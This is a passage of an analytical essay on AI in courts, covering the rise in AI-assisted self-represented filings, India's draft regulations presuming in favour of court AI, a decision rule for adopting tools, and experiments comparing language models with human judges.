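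The rise steepened over time. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that total filings in the 2025 fiscal year were 14.4% above their 2005 to 2022 average, and that self-represented cases accounted for 59% of the growth. A 10% increase like the one in the invented court is therefore plausible, although AI may not have caused all of the observed growth.

Everyone got access to chatbots at once, so there are no similar courts without them to use as a comparison. Shah and Levy instead rely on the pattern of the increase. The self-represented share stayed near 11% for two decades, then rose sharply in simpler kinds of case, such as civil rights and consumer credit. It hardly rose in patent and securities cases, where a well-written complaint is a small part of the work. The 2025 count exceeded the previous record in all but six states, which makes a local explanation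 unlikely. In a random sample, a detector flagged AI-generated text in 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

AI probably explains some of the increase in self-represented filings, but visible AI drafting is too rare to explain all of it. Extra cases make up about 35% of these filings since ChatGPT's release. In the two categories that Cohen-Sasson studied closely, the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting rose by only about 10 percentage points. The rest of the increase could come from people who took advice from a chatbot but wrote the complaint themselves, or from something unrelated to AI.

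Self-represented cases also generate more work. By the second quarter of 2025, they averaged 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before. Because there were also more cases, total entries per court were 158% higher. Yet Shah and Levy found that about the same share of these cases was resolved within 180 days as before the pandemic. So far, federal courts seem to have absorbed the extra work without visibly slowing down. It is unclear from the data whether judges are working longer hours or spending less time on each filing.

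A law firm that represents employers counted 49% more self-represented employment suits in 2025 than in 2024, according to *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026). *AI-Generated Legal Filings Creating Burdens for Court System* (GigaLaw) reports that one judge called the problem "an existential threat to the federal courts". Colbert (2026) argues in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* that judges and clerks must spend more time issuing corrective orders and explaining basic procedure, but concedes that comprehensive data on AI-assisted litigation do not exist.

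The time courts lose to false citations is even harder to estimate. Trackers count the cases in which someone cited an invented authority, but not how long the judge, the clerk and the other side spent looking for it.

### Entering court and getting a remedy

More filings burden courts, but they may also benefit people who previously had no way to bring a claim. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Zhong, a litigant who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, called AI "a game changer" that let him draft and file legal briefs. He has had some early success.

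Cohen-Sasson tested whether such plaintiffs do better in general. He flagged complaints as probably AI-drafted if they combined unusually even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints not written on a court form, the flagged ones cited more law, but courts dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others. Few cases of either kind reached a clear judgment. Plaintiffs won three of 47 flagged cases and 28 of 333 unflagged ones, which is too few wins to tell whether AI made any difference.

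This does not mean that AI made anyone's case worse. Lawyers may turn away people with weak claims, who then ask a chatbot. A fair test would compare similar claims with and without AI help. Cohen-Sasson points out that if the win rate stays constant while filings rise, more people win in total. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* is sceptical of legal technology generally and finds little evidence that it helps people, but notes a hint in Shah and Levy's data that AI might be helping people get into court without lawyers.

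It is less clear that the poorest people benefit most. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford to file, fell from 42% to 36%. Because the total rose so much, these shares imply that fee-waiver cases still increased, from roughly 1,750 to 2,300 a quarter, but the number of better-off plaintiffs grew faster. Zhong, for example, is a software engineering manager at Google.

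Using a chatbot well also takes some ability to spot its mistakes. Sargeant describes a small US study by Hagan in which 15 people tried an AI tool for legal help. The tool gave them invented citations and referred them to the wrong jurisdictions, yet their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6. Seven treated its answers as a starting point for more research, while four picked out legal details without checking them. Uptake was uneven between groups in earlier projects to put UK court services online, and the same could happen with AI.

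Some people who need protection never appear in court. If a defendant does not respond to a claim, an American court can give the plaintiff a default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted one. In 4% of them, defects should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10% the court should have awarded less. The researchers built an assistant that checks each file against the legal requirements and quotes the passages it relies on. They tested it with 66 law students, who had more time than court staff, and regard the result as a proof of concept. A tool like this could make the system fairer to absent defendants without making it faster.

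Translating judgments widens access less than the number of translations suggests. A Tamil version of a Supreme Court ruling helps the Chennai shopkeeper understand the law, but she also needs to follow her own hearing and read the wholesaler's documents. Counting translations does not show whether anyone reads them or whether they are accurate enough to rely on. Live transcription could help a deaf litigant follow a hearing. The planned Adalat AI evaluation could test this, but J-PAL does not list access for disabled people among the outcomes.

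### Which tools "demonstrably" reduce delay?

Accuracy alone does not prove that a tool reduces delay. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal justice, separates how well a tool predicts, how it compares with people, and what judges do with its advice. So far, such advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A tool's speed does not prove that it reduces delay either, because a fast summary saves no time if the judge still reads the whole file.

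A sensible test would compare courts that have a tool with similar courts that don't, measuring cases closed or time to judgment, with checking time included. A research and drafting assistant like JudgeGPT comes closest to passing this test, provided that judges also get the training. A strict committee could still ask for a second year of data, or for the number of cases each judge closed, before relying on the 6.3% figure. Chatbot accounts alone may not have the same effect, since judges without the specific training used the tool much less.

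Lok Adalat chatbots would not qualify under the draft by reducing delay, because resolution times did not improve when researchers tested them. They might still qualify by improving access, if greater engagement led to fairer or more lasting settlements. SUVAS would also have to qualify by improving access, which would require evidence about its accuracy and its readers. SUPACE and the document sorters may well save staff time, which the draft counts separately as administrative efficiency, but that would not show that they shorten cases.

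Transcription is the most promising use that has not yet passed. It addresses a shortage of typists in Indian courts, and the Patna judge's experience shows how large the gain could be where judges write everything by hand. Transcription would pass in Odisha if the courtrooms that received Adalat AI closed more cases than those that did not, after judges had checked the transcripts. Kerala would still need its own figures, because its courts work in a different language and may have had more typists to begin with.

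## Should the law presume in favour of AI in courts?

There is so little evidence on most court tools that supporters of the presumption have to defend it as a way of acting under uncertainty.

### Delay, real courts and inertia

Delay is itself an injustice, and the law already treats it as one. Article 21 of India's Constitution forbids the state to take away life or personal liberty except by a procedure established by law. In *Hussainara Khatoon* (1979), the Supreme Court considered the cases of prisoners in Bihar, some of whom had waited for trial longer than the maximum sentence they faced. It held that no procedure is fair unless it provides a reasonably speedy trial. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a hearing within a reasonable time in civil as well as criminal cases. In *Zimmermann and Steiner v. Switzerland* (1983), the European Court of Human Rights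 held that a temporary backlog excuses delay only if the state acts promptly to reduce it.

On this view, courts can do harm by refusing a useful tool. A man who spends an unnecessary year in jail awaiting trial loses that year whether the cause is bad software or an understaffed registry. The Takshashila Institution's *Policy Advisory*, the main submission in favour of Regulations 16 and 17, treats the harms of adopting too little AI as no less real than those of adopting it carelessly.

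Article 21 protects the right to a speedy trial, whether the speed comes from software or a second stenographer. That right supports a presumption in favour of tools that have been shown to shorten cases, but it is a much weaker reason to favour AI in general.

Supporters can also say that critics compare AI with an ideal court instead of a real one. Even if transcription software gets one word in twenty wrong, the judge in Patna who wrote testimony by hand probably left out far more. A judge with a long list of hearings may not read every page of a file. I find no good answer to this argument in principle.

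 In practice, though, the comparison requires someone to count human errors as well as the software's, and courts rarely do.

Jaiswal takes the rule to be aimed at inertia. Officials can expect public blame if they approve a tool that invents a precedent, but they will probably never hear about it if they reject a good one, because the people who waited longer don't know why. This gives committees a reason to refuse more often than they should, and a duty to explain each refusal helps counter it.

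It is less clear how much inertia there is in India. SUPACE was still a pilot five years after its launch in April 2021, according to National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026), but that could be because the courts were slow or because the tool was not good enough. Adalat AI, meanwhile, spread to thousands of courtrooms without a presumption in favour of AI.

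Individual judges adopt AI faster than committees approve it. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations*, published by the Alternative Law Forum, cite a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44% of responding judges had used ChatGPT or similar tools for work, while only 9% had received any training or information about AI. This partly supports a presumption in favour of adoption, because a court that refuses to approve a tool will not keep AI out if some of its judges use an unapproved one. But it also suggests that courts lack training and rules rather than enthusiasm. Where slow committees are the problem, a deadline for their decisions would be a more direct remedy than a presumption.

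### Who should have to find the evidence?

Like Mishra and colleagues, Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R object that the presumption puts the burden on the wrong side. They call it arbitrary because no comprehensive study shows that AI improves judicial outcomes without compromising constitutional values. They also read Regulation 16 as obliging officers to use AI unless they record reasons for not doing so. But the regulation requires reasons only for restricting a tool or refusing to permit it, which doesn't cover a judge who chooses not to use an approved tool.

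Supporters can reply that the presumption excludes untested and discriminatory tools if committees read the qualifiers "demonstrably" and "responsible" strictly. That is a good answer at the approval stage, but it does little to help a litigant who encounters the tool after approval and has to prove harm.

Suppose the Chennai shopkeeper heard the wholesaler's driver testify that the lorry left the depot empty. She cannot tell whether the summary on the judge's screen included the remark. She would need the summary to prove it was left out. She would also need the software's error record, and perhaps an expert to examine it, to show that the software often makes such omissions. Regulation 38(2) requires courts to conduct audits in-house and bars them from sharing source code, algorithms or datasets with outsiders for an audit elsewhere. Even the Takshashila Institution thinks this undermines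 trust, and it proposes using security-cleared outside auditors bound by confidentiality.

Indian evidence law deals with a similar imbalance in the opposite way. Under section 109 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, 2023, a person who has special knowledge of a fact bears the burden of proving it. A passenger accused of travelling without a ticket, for example, must prove that he had one. The section does not govern an AI Committee's decisions, but its logic applies because the court and its supplier know how the software performs and the shopkeeper does not.

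How sure a committee must be before it approves a tool is a separate question from who must supply the evidence. A law could favour adoption in doubtful cases and still make the supplier do the testing. The Takshashila Institution suggests that courts test each system separately by caste, religion, sex, gender, disability, language and economic status, and enter the results in the AI Register, the draft's public record of court AI. If courts also published error rates for omitted testimony, the shopkeeper could cite them. The objection about burdens is therefore strong against making litigants prove harm, but weaker against a lenient standard for approval.

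### Errors that repeat across courts

An error in how software interprets a Tamil idiom recurs in every courtroom that uses the software, whereas a judge who misunderstands the idiom gets only some of their own cases wrong.

Using the same software in both courts also weakens appeals, which work partly because a second judge may notice what the first one missed. If a trial judge overlooks an important fact in one case in ten, and the appeal judge independently overlooks it in one in ten of those, the mistake survives in one case in a hundred. If both judges instead rely on the same software summary, which omits the fact in one case in twenty, the mistake survives in five cases in a hundred, even though the software misses the fact half as often as either judge.

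Supporters can reply that a repeated mistake is easier to correct in software, because one update can fix it everywhere, whereas retraining thousands of judges takes time. That is true once somebody has found the fault, but an update does not reopen cases already decided, and it can introduce a new fault. SFLC.in's *Comments on the draft ‘Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence’* (2026), a submission from a digital rights group, criticised the lack of specific provisions for reviewing updates. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes cancelling a tool's approval after any material change until the court has reassessed it.

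If courts used different tools, they would be less likely to share the same mistakes, but similar litigants would face different technology depending on where they sue, a problem Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R raise. No arrangement removes both problems. A reasonable compromise would be for an appeal court not to rely on the trial court's software for the facts in dispute.

### A regulator that promotes what it regulates

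The Supreme Court of India would have its new Apex Body both regulate and promote AI in the judiciary. The body's Judicial Committee must "innovate, develop and deploy" tools to assist adjudication. Mishra and colleagues point out that the same hierarchy would approve, audit and review those tools, and that no outsider would review the Apex Body's decisions.

Courts do not need a single body to both promote AI and oversee it. The arrangement has some merit, since people who build software know where it fails, and handing oversight to a ministry would threaten judicial independence. But the United States split its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Indian courts could likewise separate the two functions while keeping both within the judiciary, as Mishra and colleagues recommend, along with periodic independent review.

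The conflict also weakens the argument from inertia, which rests on the assumption that officials gain nothing by approving a tool. Under the draft, the most senior officials have a duty to promote AI and will publish annual reports on its use. They already have reasons to approve tools, and the presumption would give them another when the evidence is doubtful.

### Presumptions in other fields

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the government to justify restricting technology. If a government restriction on the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes infringes people's rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Act defines such an interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means, and gives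 examples such as preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes.

ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* backed a similar bill because it would shift the burden to the government, so citizens would no longer have to persuade officials that a technology is lawful. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* was more critical, noting that such laws make AI harder to regulate just as large companies race to build data centres. It also reported bills in Ohio and South Dakota and a failed one in Idaho. The New Hampshire House passed the state's bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026).

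Like these laws, Regulation 16 requires anyone who restricts AI to give reasons, but its standard is much lower. A restriction need only be reasonable and go no further than the concern requires. Montana's law also uses "demonstrably" to describe the need for a restriction, whereas India's regulation uses it to describe the benefit of the tool.

The larger difference is whom the rule protects. Montana's law rests on the idea that people may use their own property and express themselves unless the state has a very good reason to stop them. A court that adopts AI is part of the state, and it uses the tool on people who usually cannot take their dispute elsewhere. If liberty supports any presumption here, it is probably one in favour of the litigant. A court has no right to compute, so the case for Regulation 16 has to rest on the claim that AI improves justice.

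The draft on AI from India's Supreme Court puts the onus on the objector, whereas the precautionary principle supports the opposite presumption. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment provides that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent threatened serious or irreversible damage. The court itself went further in *Vellore Citizens' Welfare Forum* (1996), requiring the developer or industrialist to show that a project is environmentally benign. In *Narmada Bachao Andolan* (2000), it limited this requirement to polluting projects whose likely damage is unknown.

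Precaution works best when one of the options is safe. Refusing a new tannery leaves a river as clean as it was, but a court that refuses new software still has its backlog. Mishra and colleagues want precaution to replace the presumption, but do not say how a committee should weigh the harm of continued delay. Their proposed no-harm principle for generative AI would be hard to satisfy if it meant no errors at all, since human translators and typists make errors too. The environmental cases are still useful because they single out harm that is serious, hard to reverse and poorly understood. A wrongful conviction influenced by a faulty summary fits that description, while a filing that software wrongly marks as unsigned usually does not.

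### A rule for doubtful cases

A simple decision rule shows when a tool of uncertain benefit is worth adopting. Let *q* be the probability that the tool does more good than harm. Let *A* be the loss if the court adopts a harmful tool, and *R* the loss if it refuses a beneficial one.

Adopting is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *A*. Refusing is a mistake with probability *q*, so its expected loss is *q* × *R*. Adopting has the lower expected loss when

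*q* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

Suppose a registry tool flags missing signatures. If clerks can undo its mistakes in a minute and it could save litigants weeks, *A* might be 1 and *R* might be 3. The threshold is then 25%, so the court should adopt the tool if the chance that it does net good is higher than that. The threshold is higher for software that summarises testimony for a judge in a criminal trial, because a missed remark could help to convict an innocent person, while a good summary saves an afternoon. With *A* at 9 and *R* at 1, it is 90%.

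If a committee thinks that each tool has a 60% chance of doing net good, it should adopt the first and refuse the second. A single default cannot produce both results. If wrongly refusing a tool would do as much harm as wrongly adopting it, the tool should be adopted when its chance of doing net good is above 50%. A general presumption in favour of adoption therefore implies that wrongful refusal does more harm than wrongful adoption, whatever the tool does. A general presumption against AI implies the opposite, and neither view is plausible for all court work.

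Human checking changes the threshold less than one might expect because it reduces both losses. If a judge checks the summary against the record, *A* might fall from 9 to 2, but *R* might also fall from 1 to 0.5 because checking uses up some of the time the software saved. The threshold is still 80%. For low-stakes work, the time spent checking can outweigh the harm it prevents, which is why the Takshashila Institution wants full verification for outputs that bear on rights, evidence or legal reasoning and lighter checks for routine notices.

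The rule has limits. Nobody can estimate *q* to the nearest percentage point, and comparing the two losses requires measuring lost time and lost liberty on one scale. The losses also fall on different people, since a refusal may slightly harm each of the thousands in the queue, while a wrongful adoption may ruin a few. Someone who believes that no saving of time can justify a greater risk of wrongful conviction will set *A* so high that the threshold approaches 100% and the rule becomes a ban. The formula cannot settle that disagreement, but it does help to identify it. Two committee members may agree that a tool will probably work and still vote differently because they disagree about *A*.

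### Trying a tool first

So far the committee has had only two choices. A trial in a few courtrooms adds a third, because the court can stop using a bad tool before most of the harm occurs.

The summarising software has a 60% chance of doing net good. Suppose a trial causes a loss of 0.3 if the tool is good, mainly because other courts wait longer for it, and a loss of 0.5 if it is bad, because it harms some people before the court withdraws it. Suppose also that the trial reveals whether the tool is good or bad.

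| Choice | Loss if the tool is good | Loss if the tool is bad | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adopt everywhere now | 0 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Try it first | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

The trial is the best choice here, and outright adoption is the worst. With these numbers, a trial beats both alternatives whenever *q* is between about 42% and 97%. Many tools that a strict committee should refuse today are therefore worth testing.

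The result depends on whether the trial can detect harm. Suppose 60 of 100 such tools are good and 40 are bad, and the trial passes every good tool and one in five bad ones. Then 60 good tools and eight bad ones pass, so a tool that passes has an 88% chance of being good, which is still below the 90% threshold. If the trial passes only one in 20 bad tools, the chance rises to 97%. A trial that measures only time saved would miss the omissions that matter most.

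Regulation 36 already allows the Appropriate Authority to order testing in a controlled environment, and National Law University, Jodhpur wants this to be compulsory for high-risk uses. Mishra and colleagues see a contradiction in the draft's assurance that real-life testing will not affect court processes, since such tests are meant to show whether the tool disrupts them. They want the rules to acknowledge that some risk will remain and specify who is liable for it. Testing in two stages would address much of this concern. A court could first run the software on closed cases, where it can count omissions without affecting anyone, and only then study how judges use the software in live cases.

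A trial of AI must also be reversible. Withdrawing the software does not give back weeks that somebody spent in jail, and a court that has let its stenographers go cannot easily return to its old methods. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R warn of courts coming to depend on private companies for transcription, research and case management. Such dependence would make a trial harder to stop. A trial therefore needs an end date, a working manual alternative and a rule that use stops if the results are inconclusive. Without that rule, the court will end up adopting the software without having decided to.

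### Grading the default

The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents lawyers who file cases in the Court, wants a more precautionary approach to replace "innovation over restraint", according to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*. It wants AI kept out of functions that directly affect litigants until adequate safeguards exist, and the Court's current tools audited before the new framework starts. LiveLaw reported that the association also wants to restrict administrative uses that materially influence outcomes, such as listing urgent matters or identifying defects in filings.

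The association is right to look at effects rather than labels, though its test, applied strictly, would cover almost everything a registry does. It is less cautious about its own members, and opposes making lawyers disclose their use of AI partly because they are already personally responsible for what they file. The same reasoning would justify trusting judges with AI, since Regulation 8 makes them solely accountable for decisions they reach with it.

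Supporters and critics are closer on risk than on the presumption. National Law University, Jodhpur welcomes Regulation 17 as a clear mandate for modernisation, yet asks for defined risk tiers and independent review of high-risk tools. SFLC.in also criticises the absence of a risk-based classification. Applied to the default itself, their concern would lead to something like this:

| Use | Default when the evidence is doubtful |
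|---|---|
| Registry tools whose mistakes staff can quickly find and undo | Adopt after a basic test |
| Transcription and translation of evidence | Try first, separately for each language |
| Summaries of testimony, or ranking cases by urgency | Keep out of live cases until tests on closed cases show that the tool is safe enough to try |
| Scoring people for future conduct | Prohibit |

Regulation 12 already requires stricter safeguards as risk rises, but it doesn't change the presumption. A committee could require more human review of a summarising tool and still have to favour adopting it, even when nobody knows what its summaries omit.

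If tools are graded, suppliers will argue that their products belong in the lowest tier, and the 25 High Courts may classify the same tool differently. Mishra and colleagues offer the simpler alternative of turning Regulations 16 and 17 into a general policy of encouraging responsible modernisation, subordinate to the other principles. That would remove the pressure to approve doubtful tools, but committees would have no rule for deciding about them and would probably fall back on existing habits. A narrower amendment could keep the useful part of the presumption by limiting it to tools that have a demonstrated benefit and whose mistakes a court can detect and undo before they cause serious harm.

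## Why should a human decide, and could AI decide some cases?

Under the Draft Regulations, software could not give judgment in an Indian court even if it made fewer mistakes than any judge. Supporters of this ban therefore need reasons that would hold even if the software were accurate. They usually say that someone must answer for a judgment, that a party deserves a hearing before a person who can understand them, and that judging needs discretion and mercy. They also say that the law gives judicial office to named people and that the public would not trust software to judge.

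Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gives the main sceptical reply. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined the usual justifications for such a right and found that none supports it in general. He would replace it with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" from a system that respects due process, privacy and equality.

Huq is less opposed to human judges than this suggests. He was writing about systems that make predictions about large numbers of people, and he thought they could not handle many civil and criminal trials. He also opposed using machines for morally charged judgments. But he considered bail and sentencing predictions feasible, and India's draft bans those outright.

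### Someone must answer for the judgment

A judge signs the judgment, gives reasons for it and can lose office for misconduct, whereas nobody can discipline software in a way that would matter to the losing party.

However, judges are less accountable than this implies. In India, a litigant generally cannot sue a judge over a wrong decision, and an honest mistake usually leads at most to a reversal on appeal. An appeal court could reverse an AI's ruling too.

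The argument is stronger when it concerns who controls the decision-maker. An article in Lawfare, a US legal publication, warns that judges who rely on language models to interpret the law give influence to private companies that do not answer to the public. Outsiders may also be able to tamper with a model. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* described research in which spending $60 on expired web domains was enough to plant a false fact in a model's training data. The false fact could then affect every court that uses the model.

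A named official could answer for choosing and testing the system, and for its error rate, but not for what happened in the Chennai shopkeeper's case. Having no one responsible for the decision in her case would be a real loss to her, though a smaller one if she could easily appeal to a human judge.

### A hearing before someone who can understand

Huq takes his hardest example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one official took the trouble to check the result.

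Huq replies that a human reviewer who rescues Taylor may also introduce mistakes into other people's cases. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, sentencing differences between judges almost doubled in some places. Studies also found that probation officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. Huq concludes that the law should focus on errors across the whole system instead of one sympathetic case.

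This reply works better for predictions than for trials. Researchers can check later whether a released prisoner reoffended, but often nobody can establish whether a witness lied. A machine is hard to calibrate without a record of right answers. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* argues that even for bail, it is difficult to show that a machine is more accurate than a judge.

Some people would want a human hearing even if it never changed the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that an AI system could correctly predict a good judge's ruling and still be undesirable as a judge, because it would base its prediction on correlations between things like syntax patterns in legal texts. If the shopkeeper won because her evidence changed the software's output, she would not have persuaded anyone.

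Huq doubts that a human hearing always shows people more respect than a machine would. A hurried official may humiliate or dislike someone, which a machine would not do. He admits he has no complete answer to the view that the state's legitimacy depends on citizens taking part personally. Someone who holds that view has good reason to insist on a judge, while someone who only wants a refund may not care. That difference favours letting the parties choose where the stakes are low.

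### Discretion and mercy

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in June 2026 that AI cannot empathise with people and "their failings and their follies". He believes a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses matter as well as logic, as reported in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

Huq answers that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. But a person can be entitled to have a plea for mercy considered even if they are not entitled to mercy. Since *Bachan Singh* (1980), Indian courts choosing between death and life imprisonment have had to consider the offender's circumstances as well as the crime. If considering a plea requires someone who can be moved by it, software cannot do it.

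A harder question is whether judges use their discretion well. Two experiments have given judges and language models the same cases.

### A simulated war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and later with law students. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general who had supported an army that committed atrocities was appealing against his conviction for aiding and abetting them. The question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

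The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants received a precedent that required such proof, which supported reversal, and others received one that did not, which supported the conviction. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant Serb who had ridiculed the tribunal. His character was meant to be legally irrelevant.

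Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it, so it worked from its own summaries of both. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. Some of the percentages are calculated from the differences and regression results in the paper.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
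|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The defendant's character influenced the judges, but the precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. The reverse was true of GPT-4o and the students. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning that it follows legal rules and ignores everything else.

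However, when the precedent favoured the defendant, GPT-4o still upheld his conviction about three times in four. These rulings were not necessarily wrong, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding. But Posner and Saran suspect that the model leans towards upholding convictions because most appeals fail, which would give a defendant with a good appeal reason to worry.

The judges' results are also hard to interpret. Only 31 judges took part, they had an hour, and the two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the judges were responding to remorse, which might be merciful, or to nationality, which would be prejudice. No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons, and three gave reasons that contradicted their own ruling, which GPT-4o never did. Written reasons are one of the main ways a judge answers for a decision,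 so if they leave out what influenced it, they offer less accountability than they seem to.

Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like the judges. Telling it to weigh sympathy did not produce a sympathy effect. Telling it to follow a legal realist approach, which takes account of policy and morality, only changed its justification for upholding the conviction. They then ran the experiment 14 more times with other models or settings, and 12 runs gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'.

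Some models that could read the full documents did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o differed because its summaries had left out the relevant details. But those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so the difference probably has another cause.

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was competent but probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided cases as students did. This does not quite follow, because students may be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's personality. Posner and Saran would let AI decide only cases where rules apply mechanically and society accepts that, with human judges keeping ultimate control.

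### A car accident and newer models

A war crimes appeal is unusual work for a judge. The follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), uses an ordinary dispute that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger was badly hurt in a car accident, and the judge had to decide which state's law governed her damages. Nebraska law allowed her the full $750,000, while Kansas law capped the award at $250,000.

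Judges sitting in Wyoming had a clear rule that required them to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Those sitting in South Dakota had a looser standard that called for the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute. The experimenters took that to be the state where both people lived.

The judges followed the law, as the experimenters defined it, 52% of the time. GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Older models varied widely, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92%, GPT-4o at 90%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout at 50%.

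Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were errors, because the South Dakota standard leaves room for judgment. The Wyoming rule is clearer, so it gives a fairer comparison. The regression results imply that, averaged across the versions of the case, judges followed the Wyoming rule about 77% of the time and the South Dakota standard about 45%. The gap between judges and GPT-5 is therefore smaller under the Wyoming rule, but it remains. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, which may explain part of the gap.

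Many judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, though the law required it in 46%. This could be the humane discretion that Sumption values, since the cap meant a badly injured woman was compensated for only a third of her loss. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial.

But most of the judges did not mention the cap's effect in their reasons, and the case for human discretion is much stronger when judges use it openly. A litigant can appeal against an open refusal to apply an unjust law, and other courts can discuss the refusal. If the judge avoids the law by stretching a different rule, the losing party may never learn why they lost.

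### Judging AI by its opinions

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, thinks the quality of a judge's decision matters more than how the judge reaches it. In *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019), he argues that courts should in principle accept software as a judge if its opinions regularly win writing competitions against human judges and it is safe from hacking. In a lecture reported by Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he said it becomes hard to explain preferring judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

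His challenge is useful because defenders of human judges have to say what they would give up accuracy for. But a writing competition is a weak test of accuracy. Language models are especially good at persuasive prose, and a panel that reads only the opinion will not notice that it left out the lorry driver's remark. A better test would give the panel the full record and include some cases where independent evidence later revealed the truth.

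The test also leaves out effects across many cases. Human judges disagree, which is unfair to litigants who get the harsher judge. Slaw's *Could Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Writing Improve Access to Justice?* gives the example of Canadian refugee adjudicators whose approval rates varied wildly. Using a single model would make outcomes depend much less on who hears the case, but it would also remove the disagreement through which courts find out that a rule works badly. Volokh's argument is therefore more convincing for routine disputes over settled rules than for cases that develop the law.

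### Judicial office

Under India's Constitution, the President appoints judges of the Supreme Court and High Courts, who must be citizens and take an oath. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. Software meets none of the Indian requirements, and a judge who simply adopted its ruling would be handing it a power that the law gave to the judge.

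This is a good reason why a court cannot appoint an AI judge through its own regulations, but it does not show that a legislature would be wrong to create one. Huq treats the American right to a jury in the same way. The right would probably rule out a machine verdict on guilt, and it may reflect a widely shared moral intuition, but that intuition still needs a defence.

A better constitutional argument for human judges is that the public and its leaders can influence the judiciary through appointments. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran doubt that voters or political leaders would accept a judge they could not influence this way. That influence can be abused, but it also lets a society change the kind of judges it has over time. If a company chose how an AI judge weighed liberty against order, the public would need another way to influence that choice.

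### Would people accept the ruling?

Sumption predicts that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a human being. In a related study, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a case that a court had decided with AI assistance. The researchers told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

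Explanations increased trust in AI-assisted court decisions, according to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 4.22 with an explanation and 2.82 without one. Emotional trust was 3.60 with an explanation and 2.72 without. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when people heard how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they heard how it had reached the result. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

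These effects are large, but even with an explanation, confidence was barely above the middle of the scale and people still leaned towards appealing. The published figures don't include a group that lost before an unaided judge, so they cannot confirm or refute Sumption's prediction.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge, but the gap narrowed when the AI process included a hearing and gave decisions that people could understand. Some of what people value in a human judge may therefore be good procedure, which courts could provide in other ways.

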